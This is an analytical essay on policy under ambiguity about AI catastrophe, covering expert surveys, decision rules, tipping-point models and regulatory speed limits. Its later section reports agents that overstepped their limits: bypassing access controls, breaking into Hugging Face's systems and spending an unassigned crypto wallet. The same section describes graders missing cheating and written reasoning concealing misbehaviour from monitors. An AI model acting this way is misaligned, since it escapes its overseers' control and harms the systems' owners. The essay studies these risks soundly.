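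Informed people can accept the outline and still reach very different overall probabilities. If someone gives each of these five steps a probability of 0.9, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the overall probability is 59%. At 0.5 per step it is about 3%, and at 0.2 it is about 0.03%. Measurement narrows the range for the main parameters in climate science, but there is little to narrow the range for these steps.

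*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what people can base their judgments of AI risk on: abstract arguments that use ambiguous concepts such as "objectives" and "intelligence", rough analogies, the single case of human evolution, guesses about the incentives of future developers, and the behaviour of present-day systems. Climate researchers have models with some validity, evidence about past changes in temperature, and precise concepts such as sea level. The essay's example of a present-day AI system, a program that learns to play video games, is out of date. AI agents now do long pieces of real work, so researchers can look for misbehaviour under much more relevant conditions. People still dispute how much this reveals about far more capable systems.

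Scenarios, which are detailed stories about how events might unfold, are another substitute. They can show that a path to catastrophe is coherent, but not how likely it is. Experiments can test parts of a scenario, but the results quickly go out of date. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to the viability of their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later do better, and language models have improved a great deal since the exercise. Climate sensitivity, by contrast, stays much the same while scientists try to measure it.

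### What the surveys and panels report

Most of the numbers in the policy debate come from asking people. The most recent come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and about 1,400 members of the public. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median expert's probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

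*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for a much shorter period. It uses a different method, a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk. Assuming no new safeguards, the panel's average probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years was 21.5%, whereas LEAP's median for 2030 is 1% even under rapid progress.

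The two results are compatible because the definitions differ. In the Delphi study, a loss of $100 billion, a million deaths, or the collapse of democratic norms each counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different harms in mind. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Their confidence interval for the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, is for the panel's average and does not show how far individual experts disagree.

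That disagreement is wide in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers were much closer together.

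| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Upper quartile 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% | Middle 90% 0% to 70% |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 10% | Middle 90% 3.5% to 15.8% |
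| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% | |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% | |

The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The gap between the two groups' answers is not surprising, because the audience had chosen to attend and its version of the question included an extra phrase about unimpeded development. A survey median therefore reveals little without a description of the sample.

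The close agreement among language models is not good evidence for 10%. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and thinks the answers are probably not independent judgements. Climate models are hard to weight because of a similar but less extreme overlap. More expensive language models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, but Kauk could not tell whether the higher estimates reflect any insight the models have into their own abilities.

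Disagreement between people is the kind of conflict that ambiguity aversion penalises. By analogy with the climate case, one could treat each expert as a model and apply the smooth rule.

An expert who states a 10% chance of catastrophe has not stated how much a given safeguard would reduce it. The surveys therefore rank the "models" by how bad things look, but not by the gain from precaution, which is the other half of the condition. The Delphi study comes closest to measuring that gain. With no new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigation only five were above 10%. These are panel averages, so they cannot show whether the most pessimistic experts expect mitigation to help most. Saeri and colleagues have released their data, which may make it possible to check this.

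### Whether the estimates can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. An insurer can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting accidents among similar drivers, but this requires a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

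Theory can also justify a probability. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any on record. No comparable law exists for AI, so estimates rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these judgements differ by orders of magnitude. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate, although the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. A smaller follow-up, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought no agreement on the level of risk. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

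Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record, which might be a reason to trust one forecaster over another, cannot reveal exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule, the Brier score.

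These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, and luck on ordinary questions outweighs the small difference between them. If they predicted the same events, much of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation with the logarithmic rule puts the total at about 100,000 forecasts. That is still far more than anyone has made about rare disasters, so the argument still holds. It also applies to low estimates, because a forecaster who puts the chance at one in a million has no record to support that figure either.

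Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to report a probability from the upper part of their range. They also say that the survey of AI researchers suffers from non-response bias. Katja Grace, who leads that survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that people underrate its method because of misunderstandings.

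Some forecasts can be tested before any catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, stresses that experts lack track records on advanced AI. It also reports a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 (Live Science, "Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). A single outcome cannot show which experts reasoned well, but it is some evidence for those who expected fast progress. It does not test whether great capability would lead to catastrophe, which is where experts disagree most.

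Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers are unreliable, it does not follow that the danger is small. A planner who uses a model set has reason to keep many models in it when estimates are unreliable, including the alarming ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is harder to answer. They hold that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, particularly if the restriction burdens some people more than others, as a ban on the open release of AI models would. This applies whether the government relies on a model set or a probability, and saying that some respondents gave high answers is not enough.

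### Why worry persists when evidence is poor

*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* explains how people could worry more about poorly understood risks without being averse to ambiguity. Suppose a thoughtful person hears about several possible threats to human survival and gives each a 10% chance of being a major one. Fully understanding any one of them would then have a 90% chance of removing the worry and a 10% chance of confirming it. Researchers can study some threats, such as climate change, fairly well, so concern about most of these will fall, while concern about a threat that nobody can study stays at about 10%.

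A reply in the comments below the essay compares this to two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of being the type that always pays and a 90% chance of being the type that never does. A player can look up the first machine's model number but can learn nothing about the second. The player will probably discover that the first is worthless and should then prefer the second, although the second machine's odds have not changed. In the same way, a rational person could worry more about AI than about climate change while thinking that better evidence would probably reduce the worry.

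The result depends on the starting figure. One commenter objected that many ideas provoke the thought that something might be a huge threat, and that about 99% of them later look harmless. If the commenter's estimate falls to 1% in those cases and rises to certainty in the rest, the starting figure should be

$$0.99\times 0.01+0.01\times 1\approx 2\%$$

Another commenter thought that 50% might be a reasonable starting point for a technology more powerful than humans. Neither figure comes from data about AI, and the evidence is too poor to narrow the gap between them much.

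This argument uses ordinary probabilities to explain why a planner who maximises expected utility might rationally spend more on AI safety than better evidence would eventually justify. If the planner then adds an ambiguity premium to a probability that is already high because evidence is lacking, the planner may count the same ignorance twice. To avoid this, the planner would need to specify separately what each model implies and how much weight it deserves, as the smooth model requires. People who give a single overall probability have usually merged the two.

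### Harms missing from the list

Surveys are also limited because, like the formal theory, they need someone to specify the outcomes first. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse than the worst known event can happen.

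In their formal model, catastrophes of type $k$ arrive at an average rate $\lambda_k$ and cause an average loss $\xi_k$. The expected loss per year from catastrophes is then

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,\xi_k$$

An analyst who relies on history includes only the types of catastrophe that have already occurred, so the total is too low. Carpenter and colleagues propose adding the missing terms through a process they call dark speculation. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate its probability and the resulting losses. An agency combines the results, publishes them and starts again with a new story.

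The United States already does something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, a government insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain alarm as well as complacency, because underwriters can assess a detailed scenario more strictly than a vague fear. The process identifies harms that people had not imagined, but it cannot show how many remain.

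A wider model set does not solve this problem, because in maxmin expected utility every probability model in the set $C$ covers the same list of states of the world. A harm that is not on the list has no probability under any of the models. A planner could add a state called "something else", but would then have to choose its probability and severity without a scenario to base them on. If the planner sets no limit on the severity, the worst case is equally bad for every policy that leaves the state possible, so maxmin cannot rank those policies.

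Climate policy faces a milder version of the problem. Scientists may have missed some harms from warming, but cutting emissions would probably reduce those too, because they have the same cause. AI safeguards usually target a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, and may do nothing about harms nobody has described. AI may also bring benefits nobody has described. Ignorance about outcomes therefore gives no clear support to any specific AI safeguard, though it may support general measures such as monitoring and the ability to shut systems down.

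### How the upper bound sets the policy

If the outcomes are known and only their probabilities are in dispute, a wider model set usually favours precaution. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe lies somewhere between 0 and an upper bound $B$. As in the earlier example, the catastrophe would reduce utility by 100 and the precaution would reduce it by 4. The precaution halves the chance of catastrophe, whatever that chance is. If the true chance is $p$, then expected utility is

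$$-100p \ \text{ without the precaution, and }\ -4-50p \ \text{ with it}$$

The precaution gains $50p-4$, which is largest under the most pessimistic models, so the Millner–Dietz–Heal condition holds. For both options the worst model is $p=B$. Maxmin therefore adopts the precaution exactly when

$$-4-50B>-100B,\quad\text{that is, when } B>8\%$$

Neither the lower end of the range nor the amount of evidence for each value within it affects this result. Raising the upper bound from 7% to 9% reverses the decision, even if the evidence for 9% is very weak.

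Other decision rules move the threshold. For rules that use weights, the table assumes that the planner gives equal weight to every value between 0 and $B$. The smooth rule has $\theta=0.2$, the strongest finite aversion in the earlier example.

| Rule | Adopts the precaution when |
|---|---|
| Maxmin | $B$ exceeds 8% |
| Smooth model, $\theta=0.2$ | $B$ exceeds about 12% |
| Expected utility | $B$ exceeds 16% |
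| Unanimity | Never, if the range includes 0 |

The unanimity rule comes from the economist Truman Bewley, whose approach Heal and Millner discuss. A decision maker who follows it prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every model, and otherwise stays with the status quo. The precaution costs 4 and gains nothing if the chance of catastrophe is zero, so a single model with no danger blocks it. The lower bound of the range matters here as the upper bound does under maxmin, and the decision maker takes the precaution only if the whole range lies above 8%. Heal and Millner find the rule very conservative, because it leaves the options unranked even when 999 of 1,000 plausible models agree.

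The surveys do not determine $B$. In the 2022 tournament, the upper quartile was 1% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. A maxmin planner would reject the precaution if the bound were 1% and adopt it if the bound were 12%. LEAP's medians of 2% and 10% also lie on either side of the threshold, although a median is not an upper bound. If the planner used the highest answer from the 2023 survey, 100%, they would accept any precaution that halved the danger and cost less than 50, so one respondent's opinion could justify giving up almost half of what the catastrophe would destroy.

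The dispute matters less when precaution is cheap. If a precaution costs $c$ and removes a share $r$ of the danger, and the catastrophe costs $L$, the maxmin threshold is $c/(rL)$. A precaution that halves the danger for a cost of 0.1 instead of 4 passes whenever $B$ exceeds 0.2%, which is below even the superforecasters' median for extinction. An expensive precaution needs a high estimate, so whether it passes depends on the choice of bound. The formula also assumes that the planner knows $r$, so a planner who is unsure whether the precaution works cannot use the bound on $p$ alone.

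### Credible threats and confidence in the evidence

One response is to admit only credible threats to the set. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) starts from the conditions under which John Rawls thought maximin reasonable and adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic. This excludes fantasies such as an alien landing, Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a forecast without evidence.

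In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that a threshold of plausibility "brings us straight back to probabilities". A regulator might accept a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant but reject a 0.001% risk that a laboratory leaks a new pathogen. To set different thresholds for different threats, the regulator needs probabilities, and a regulator who has them can compare expected costs and benefits. Phillips-Robins recommends doing so, with a written justification whenever the result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous losses. He also notes that an estimate with a very high variance should move an analyst only a little from their prior view. For AI, however, analysts also disagree about the prior view.

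The objection is correct for any test that uses a cut-off probability, but people can also judge credibility by asking whether someone has described a mechanism, whether researchers have observed any of its steps, and whether known facts rule it out. Severe warming passes easily. Loss of control over AI has less support but also passes, because the argument for it has definite steps, some of which researchers can study in current systems. This is enough to reject the view that the danger is fantasy, but not to determine whether the upper bound is 5% or 12%, and the policy in the example depends on that difference.

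Regulators in other fields set numerical limits on risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website for the Delphi study, most established frameworks would classify a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require mitigation. Those frameworks normally cover hazards such as power plants, whose failure rates engineers can estimate. Applying the same limit to the average of a panel's opinions assumes that the opinions are as reliable as the engineers' estimates.

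The economist Brian Hill has proposed a rule that uses the quality of the evidence directly. The decision maker has a series of nested model sets. A narrow set contains the models that seem most likely to be right, and each wider set allows greater confidence that it contains the truth. The stakes of the decision determine how much confidence is needed, and therefore which set to use. *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability, and Decision* (Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill, 2017) applies this approach to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which often state both how likely a finding is and how confident scientists are in it.

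Suppose a planner has low confidence that the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, medium confidence that it is between 0.1% and 12%, and high confidence that it is between 0 and 70%. Under maxmin, the planner rejects the same precaution as before if low confidence is enough for the decision, and adopts it if the decision requires medium or high confidence. A possible catastrophe raises the stakes, so the planner will tend to use the widest range, whose upper end has the least evidence behind it. Under Bewley's unanimity rule, the precaution fails with all three ranges, because they all include values below 8%.

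The rule therefore makes the reasons for using a wide set of models more explicit, but a planner must still choose between guarding against the worst model and waiting for agreement. The lack of an agreed mechanism strengthens the case for AI precaution only for a planner who already guards against the worst model and has reason to think the precaution works. For other planners, its effect is undecided. Hill's approach is also easier to apply to climate change, because the IPCC has a formal procedure for grading confidence. Survey percentiles are a poor substitute, since they measure how many people hold a view, not how well the evidence supports it.

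## Gradual damage, sudden harm and the chance to learn in time

Some climate damage may come abruptly, and some dangers from AI would build up over years, although people who compare the two problems often say that warming is slow enough for governments to watch and adjust, while an AI catastrophe could happen all at once. Speed matters for precaution because a government that expects to learn more before the harm arrives has a reason to wait. But in both cases, whether anyone notices the danger while there is still time to act matters more than how fast the harm comes.

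### Climate can tip and AI harm can build up

A climate tipping point is a change that lower temperatures would not undo for a very long time. Warming could release methane from permafrost and the shallow ocean floor, which would cause more warming and release more methane. Shrinking ice sheets would reflect less sunlight. Oceans, soils and forests could absorb less carbon dioxide.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative route to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together cause harm.

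Kasirzadeh's thought experiment is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms threatened humanity's survival on its own. The example illustrates how slow damage could end in a fast collapse, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

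*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence without a triggering event or any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, consumers and citizens. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence weakens, and so does the influence of voting and consumer choice. Losses in one area can deepen losses in another, for example when economic power shapes politics.

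The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel threatened by a technology organise, vote and resist, and Jedlička thinks this makes a smooth slide into disaster unlikely. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička also expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict. Resistance could correct the course of development or cause harm itself.

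### A climate threshold at an unknown temperature

*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds tipping points to DICE. The model's planner knows that crossing some temperature will permanently change the climate system, but not which temperature. In one version, the change raises climate sensitivity from 3°C to 4°C, 5°C or 6°C. In the other, it slows the removal of carbon dioxide from the air by 25%, 50% or 75%. The planner can adjust policy every year, before and after the change.

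In the main runs, the planner thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far and 4.27°C. If the temperature rises from $T_t$ to $T_{t+1}$ without passing that upper bound, the chance of crossing the threshold is

$$h=\frac{T_{t+1}-T_t}{4.27-T_t}$$

Warming without crossing the threshold can increase the danger of the next tenth of a degree while reducing the total danger ahead. A rise from 1.0°C to 1.1°C has about a 3% chance of crossing the threshold. If the world reaches 3.0°C without crossing it, the next tenth of a degree has about an 8% chance, because the threshold must lie in the smaller range that remains. But the chance of crossing it before a peak of 3.3°C has fallen from about 70% to 24%.

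Tipping points affect the best carbon tax in two ways. The marginal hazard effect is that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide makes crossing the threshold more likely. The differential welfare impact is that an extra tonne does a different amount of harm after the threshold is crossed than before, for example because it causes more warming once climate sensitivity has risen to 6°C.

Lemoine and Traeger treat yearly temperature fluctuations as ordinary risk and the location of the threshold as ambiguous. Let $V_0$ be the value of the future if the world does not cross the threshold next year, and $V_1$ the value if it does. The planner values the uncertain future at

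$$V_{\text{eff}}=\phi^{-1}\big[(1-h)\,\phi(V_0)+h\,\phi(V_1)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the concave function of the smooth ambiguity model. For a planner who is neutral about ambiguity, a small increase in $h$ does harm in proportion to $V_0-V_1$. Ambiguity aversion multiplies this harm by

$$\frac{\phi(V_0)-\phi(V_1)}{(V_0-V_1)\,\phi'(V_{\text{eff}})}$$

The multiplier is above 1 when $h$ is small and below 1 when $h$ is large. The table shows the most a planner would give up to halve the chance of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 100 units, with $\phi(U)=-e^{-\theta U}$ as in the earlier examples.

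| Ambiguity aversion $\theta$ | To cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% | To cut the chance from 20% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.05 | 7.1 | 13.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Every level of aversion in the table raises the amount for the 1% danger. For the 20% danger, mild aversion raises it, but strong aversion cuts it to about a third of the neutral figure. A strongly averse planner regards a 20% chance of catastrophe as equivalent to a certain loss of 92. Halving that chance reduces the equivalent loss only to 88, so the planner would refuse to pay 4 to halve it.

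This differs from the example with models S and D, where greater aversion always favoured the precaution. In that example, the planner was unsure which model was right but treated the 20% chance within model D as an ordinary risk, whereas here the ambiguity is about whether the catastrophe happens at all. Whether greater aversion favours the precaution therefore depends partly on which uncertainty the planner regards as ambiguous, and for AI there is no agreed way to decide that.

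Aversion also changes the differential welfare impact in two opposing ways. It gives more weight to the world after the threshold, where an extra tonne usually does more harm, and less weight to the much more likely world in which nothing has tipped. In the climate runs, the second effect is usually larger, which lowers the tax.

The overall effect on the carbon tax is small. Without tipping points, the best tax for 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The most severe tipping points raise it to $13.50 or $14 before accounting for ambiguity aversion. For tipping points of medium strength, extreme ambiguity aversion adds another 6% in 2015 and between 7% and 12% in 2050. In the journal version, *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) also describe the increase as small. It is much smaller than the effect of Weitzman's steep damage function in the DICE experiment.

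The increase also depends on a low yearly chance of crossing the threshold. In the example with a loss of 100, aversion stops raising the value of a small reduction in danger once the yearly danger exceeds about 34% at $\theta=0.02$, 19% at $\theta=0.05$ and 5% at $\theta=0.2$. Most estimates of the yearly danger from AI are below these levels. Even the Delphi panel's 21.5% over five years, which used a broad definition of catastrophe, is slightly less than 5% a year. Someone who expects disaster within a few years could put the danger above these levels, and strong ambiguity aversion would then reduce what they would pay for a partial safeguard.

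### If the harm is final

After human extinction or a permanent loss of control, no policy could improve matters, so $V_1$ is a fixed number. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of a political elite that plunders its country and risks an uprising. If an uprising would take both its power and its wealth, the elite has more reason to avoid one. If the elite could keep its wealth, the money might be worth even more to it after it lost power, so it would plunder more and accept a higher risk of an uprising.

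A final AI catastrophe resembles the uprising that takes everything. Climate policy is valuable partly because it makes life better after a tipping point, for example by keeping carbon dioxide low enough that a more sensitive climate does less damage. Such preparations are worthless against a final catastrophe, where precautions help only by making it less likely. In the climate runs, ambiguity aversion raises the carbon tax through the tax's effect on the probability of tipping. The part of the climate result that favours precaution is therefore the part that could carry over to AI, provided that AI precautions do lower the probability of catastrophe.

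The timing of the cost also matters. The table above assumes that the planner pays for precaution whether or not the catastrophe happens, as with money spent today. Suppose instead that precaution only reduces later income, which a final catastrophe would destroy anyway. The planner then loses 100 in a catastrophe with or without the precaution, but the precaution makes the catastrophe less likely. At $\theta=0.2$, the planner would now give up 4 units of that later income to halve either the 1% or the 20% danger. The finality of the catastrophe thus removes one of the reasons why strong aversion might reduce precaution.

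In an accumulative catastrophe, society weakens before it collapses. Measures that help a weakened society, such as backup power or reliable news sources, keep their value, and both effects in the climate model apply.

### What waiting costs

The example with models S and D can show how much suddenness matters. The precaution costs 4 and lowers the expected loss under D from 20 to 14, including that cost. Now suppose the government can wait for evidence about which model is right.

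If the harm is gradual, evidence arrives while the government can still act. Acting late costs the same 4 as acting early but lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 12%, rather than 10%, so the total loss under D is 16. If the harm is sudden, the evidence comes only with the catastrophe, and the loss from waiting under D is the full 20. Under S, a government that waits never pays for the precaution.

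| | Model S | Model D | Weighted average | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | −4 | −14 | −5 | 10 |
| Wait, gradual harm | 0 | −16 | −1.6 | 16 |
| Wait, sudden harm | 0 | −20 | −2 | 20 |

Under D, acting now is better than waiting by 2 units if harm is gradual and by 6 if it is sudden. The Millner–Dietz–Heal condition holds in both cases, since acting now helps most under the worse model, but the effect is stronger for sudden harm. For sudden harm, the thresholds for acting now are unchanged, at a $\theta$ of about 0.12 under the smooth rule and a weight of 40% on D under expected utility. For gradual harm, they rise to about 0.22 and 67%.

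Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let $r$ be the probability that, if D is true, clear evidence arrives in time and the government acts on it. The advantage of acting now under D is then

$$6-4r$$

If $r$ is one half, the advantage is 4 and the expected-utility planner needs a weight of 50% on D. Slow harm that nobody recognises, the kind Kulveit and colleagues fear, has a low $r$ and should count as sudden for this purpose, while a fast catastrophe with obvious precursors has a high $r$. Climate policy also has an $r$ below 1, because governments can see the temperature record and still respond slowly.

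The example also assumes that a precaution works as well before anyone has seen the danger as it does afterward. Engineers usually learn how to prevent failures by studying earlier ones, so if harm comes without precursors, a safeguard designed in advance may fail. At a cost of 4, the precaution does better than inaction only if it brings the chance of catastrophe under model D below 16%. So suddenness strengthens the case for early precaution when some available measure works without earlier failures to learn from. If there is no such measure, suddenness makes the outcome under model D worse without strengthening that case.

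### Whether sudden harm would give warning

The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are some of the best evidence about $r$. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. The company then set up a public page for cases in which its agents acted without authorisation. By mid-October the page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

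One agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the funds to complete a task. Both agents' written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted. The second agent concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

These cases bear on the claim that misaligned systems would seek access and resources. The agents took access they had not been given, but they did so to finish tasks that people had set them, and the cases are not evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived.

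Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that came before the July breach, and OpenAI said in a statement reported by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had already seen agents use the internet in unintended ways. The breach happened anyway, so the value of $r$ depends on whether someone finds a warning, understands it and responds, as well as on whether the warning exists.

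OpenAI found many of its cases late. All four that it added in mid-October took place in June, and it did not know about three of them until August or September. An automated grader, an AI model that scores other models' work, accepted some of the answers that the hospital-data agent obtained improperly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, warns that a grader that misses cheating rewards it and makes it more likely next time. Axios reports that OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach. Under those conditions, missing a warning loses time and can also make the behaviour more likely to recur.

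Warnings may also become harder to detect. Researchers learned what the agents were considering partly by reading the reasoning the agents wrote out. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, in OpenAI's tests, the written reasoning of its newer Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. A system able to carry out a decisive takeover would presumably also be better at hiding its preparations, so a period without warnings would be weak evidence of safety.

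Even clear evidence may not lead to action. OpenAI's risk policy defines a "critical" level of capability in cybersecurity. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who thought that, on a plain reading, the Hugging Face incident met the definition, but it also noted that the definition's vague wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about this. According to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, American transparency laws do not cover such events.

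There is also evidence of correction. OpenAI says it has cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward). These changes came within months, after incidents whose known damage was limited. This is how learning from gradual harm should work, and it suggests that $r$ is well above zero for dangers that first appear as small failures.

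The list of incidents is little help in estimating how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI decides what to publish and the reports do not give a rate per task. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public reports usually leave out the sensitive records needed to find causes, such as an agent's written reasoning and browser history. An increase in reports could come from more misbehaviour, more use of agents or better detection.

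It is also unclear how far the incidents should raise the weight on model D, because careless but controllable agents would produce some of them too. Suppose the planner starts with a weight of 10% on D. If incidents like these are twice as likely under D as under S, the weight rises to 18%. An expected-utility planner who fears sudden harm would act now only if the incidents were at least six times as likely under D. A planner who expects gradual harm and timely evidence would act now only if they were at least 18 times as likely.

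Monitoring is even harder for accumulative harm. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system, but acknowledges that researchers have yet to identify the signals that would show society approaching a threshold. Climate scientists cannot say where the tipping points are, even with more than a century of temperature records.

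### Learning by doing and by waiting

If evidence is partial and often late, a regulator could slow development rather than choose between full precaution and none. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, studies when this is the best policy. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it cannot scale back down afterward.

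The company can learn by doing or by waiting. It learns by doing when it scales up and sees effects that a small deployment would not show. This is risky because the company cannot undo the scaling if the news is bad. It learns by waiting when it keeps the scale fixed and effects appear over time, such as a side effect that emerges only after several years, but waiting delays the benefits. The planner in the tipping-point model learns about the threshold only by doing, since a safe year at 2°C gives no information about whether 2.1°C is safe.

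OpenAI's incidents involved both kinds of learning. In June the company gave capable agents difficult tasks, which produced the behaviour, and it found some of that behaviour in the records only in August or September. A developer that had trained and released a more capable model in the meantime would have done so without this information.

A regulator in this model does not know what the company will learn, how quickly, or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), shows that a simple tax on research can fail badly under this uncertainty. In the worst case, the company learns nothing for a while, and then the continued absence of disasters makes it just optimistic enough to carry on when society, with the same information, would prefer to stop. The potential loss has no upper limit, and a hard cap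 on development prevents it.

The later paper adds time and finds that the best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The company may go slower. The intuition is that the company is at least as keen on the technology as society is, so if it stops short of the cap, it must have learned something discouraging, and society gains from its restraint too.

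Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to abandon later. With maxmin planning over several periods, the regulator sometimes does have reason to abandon the original plan.

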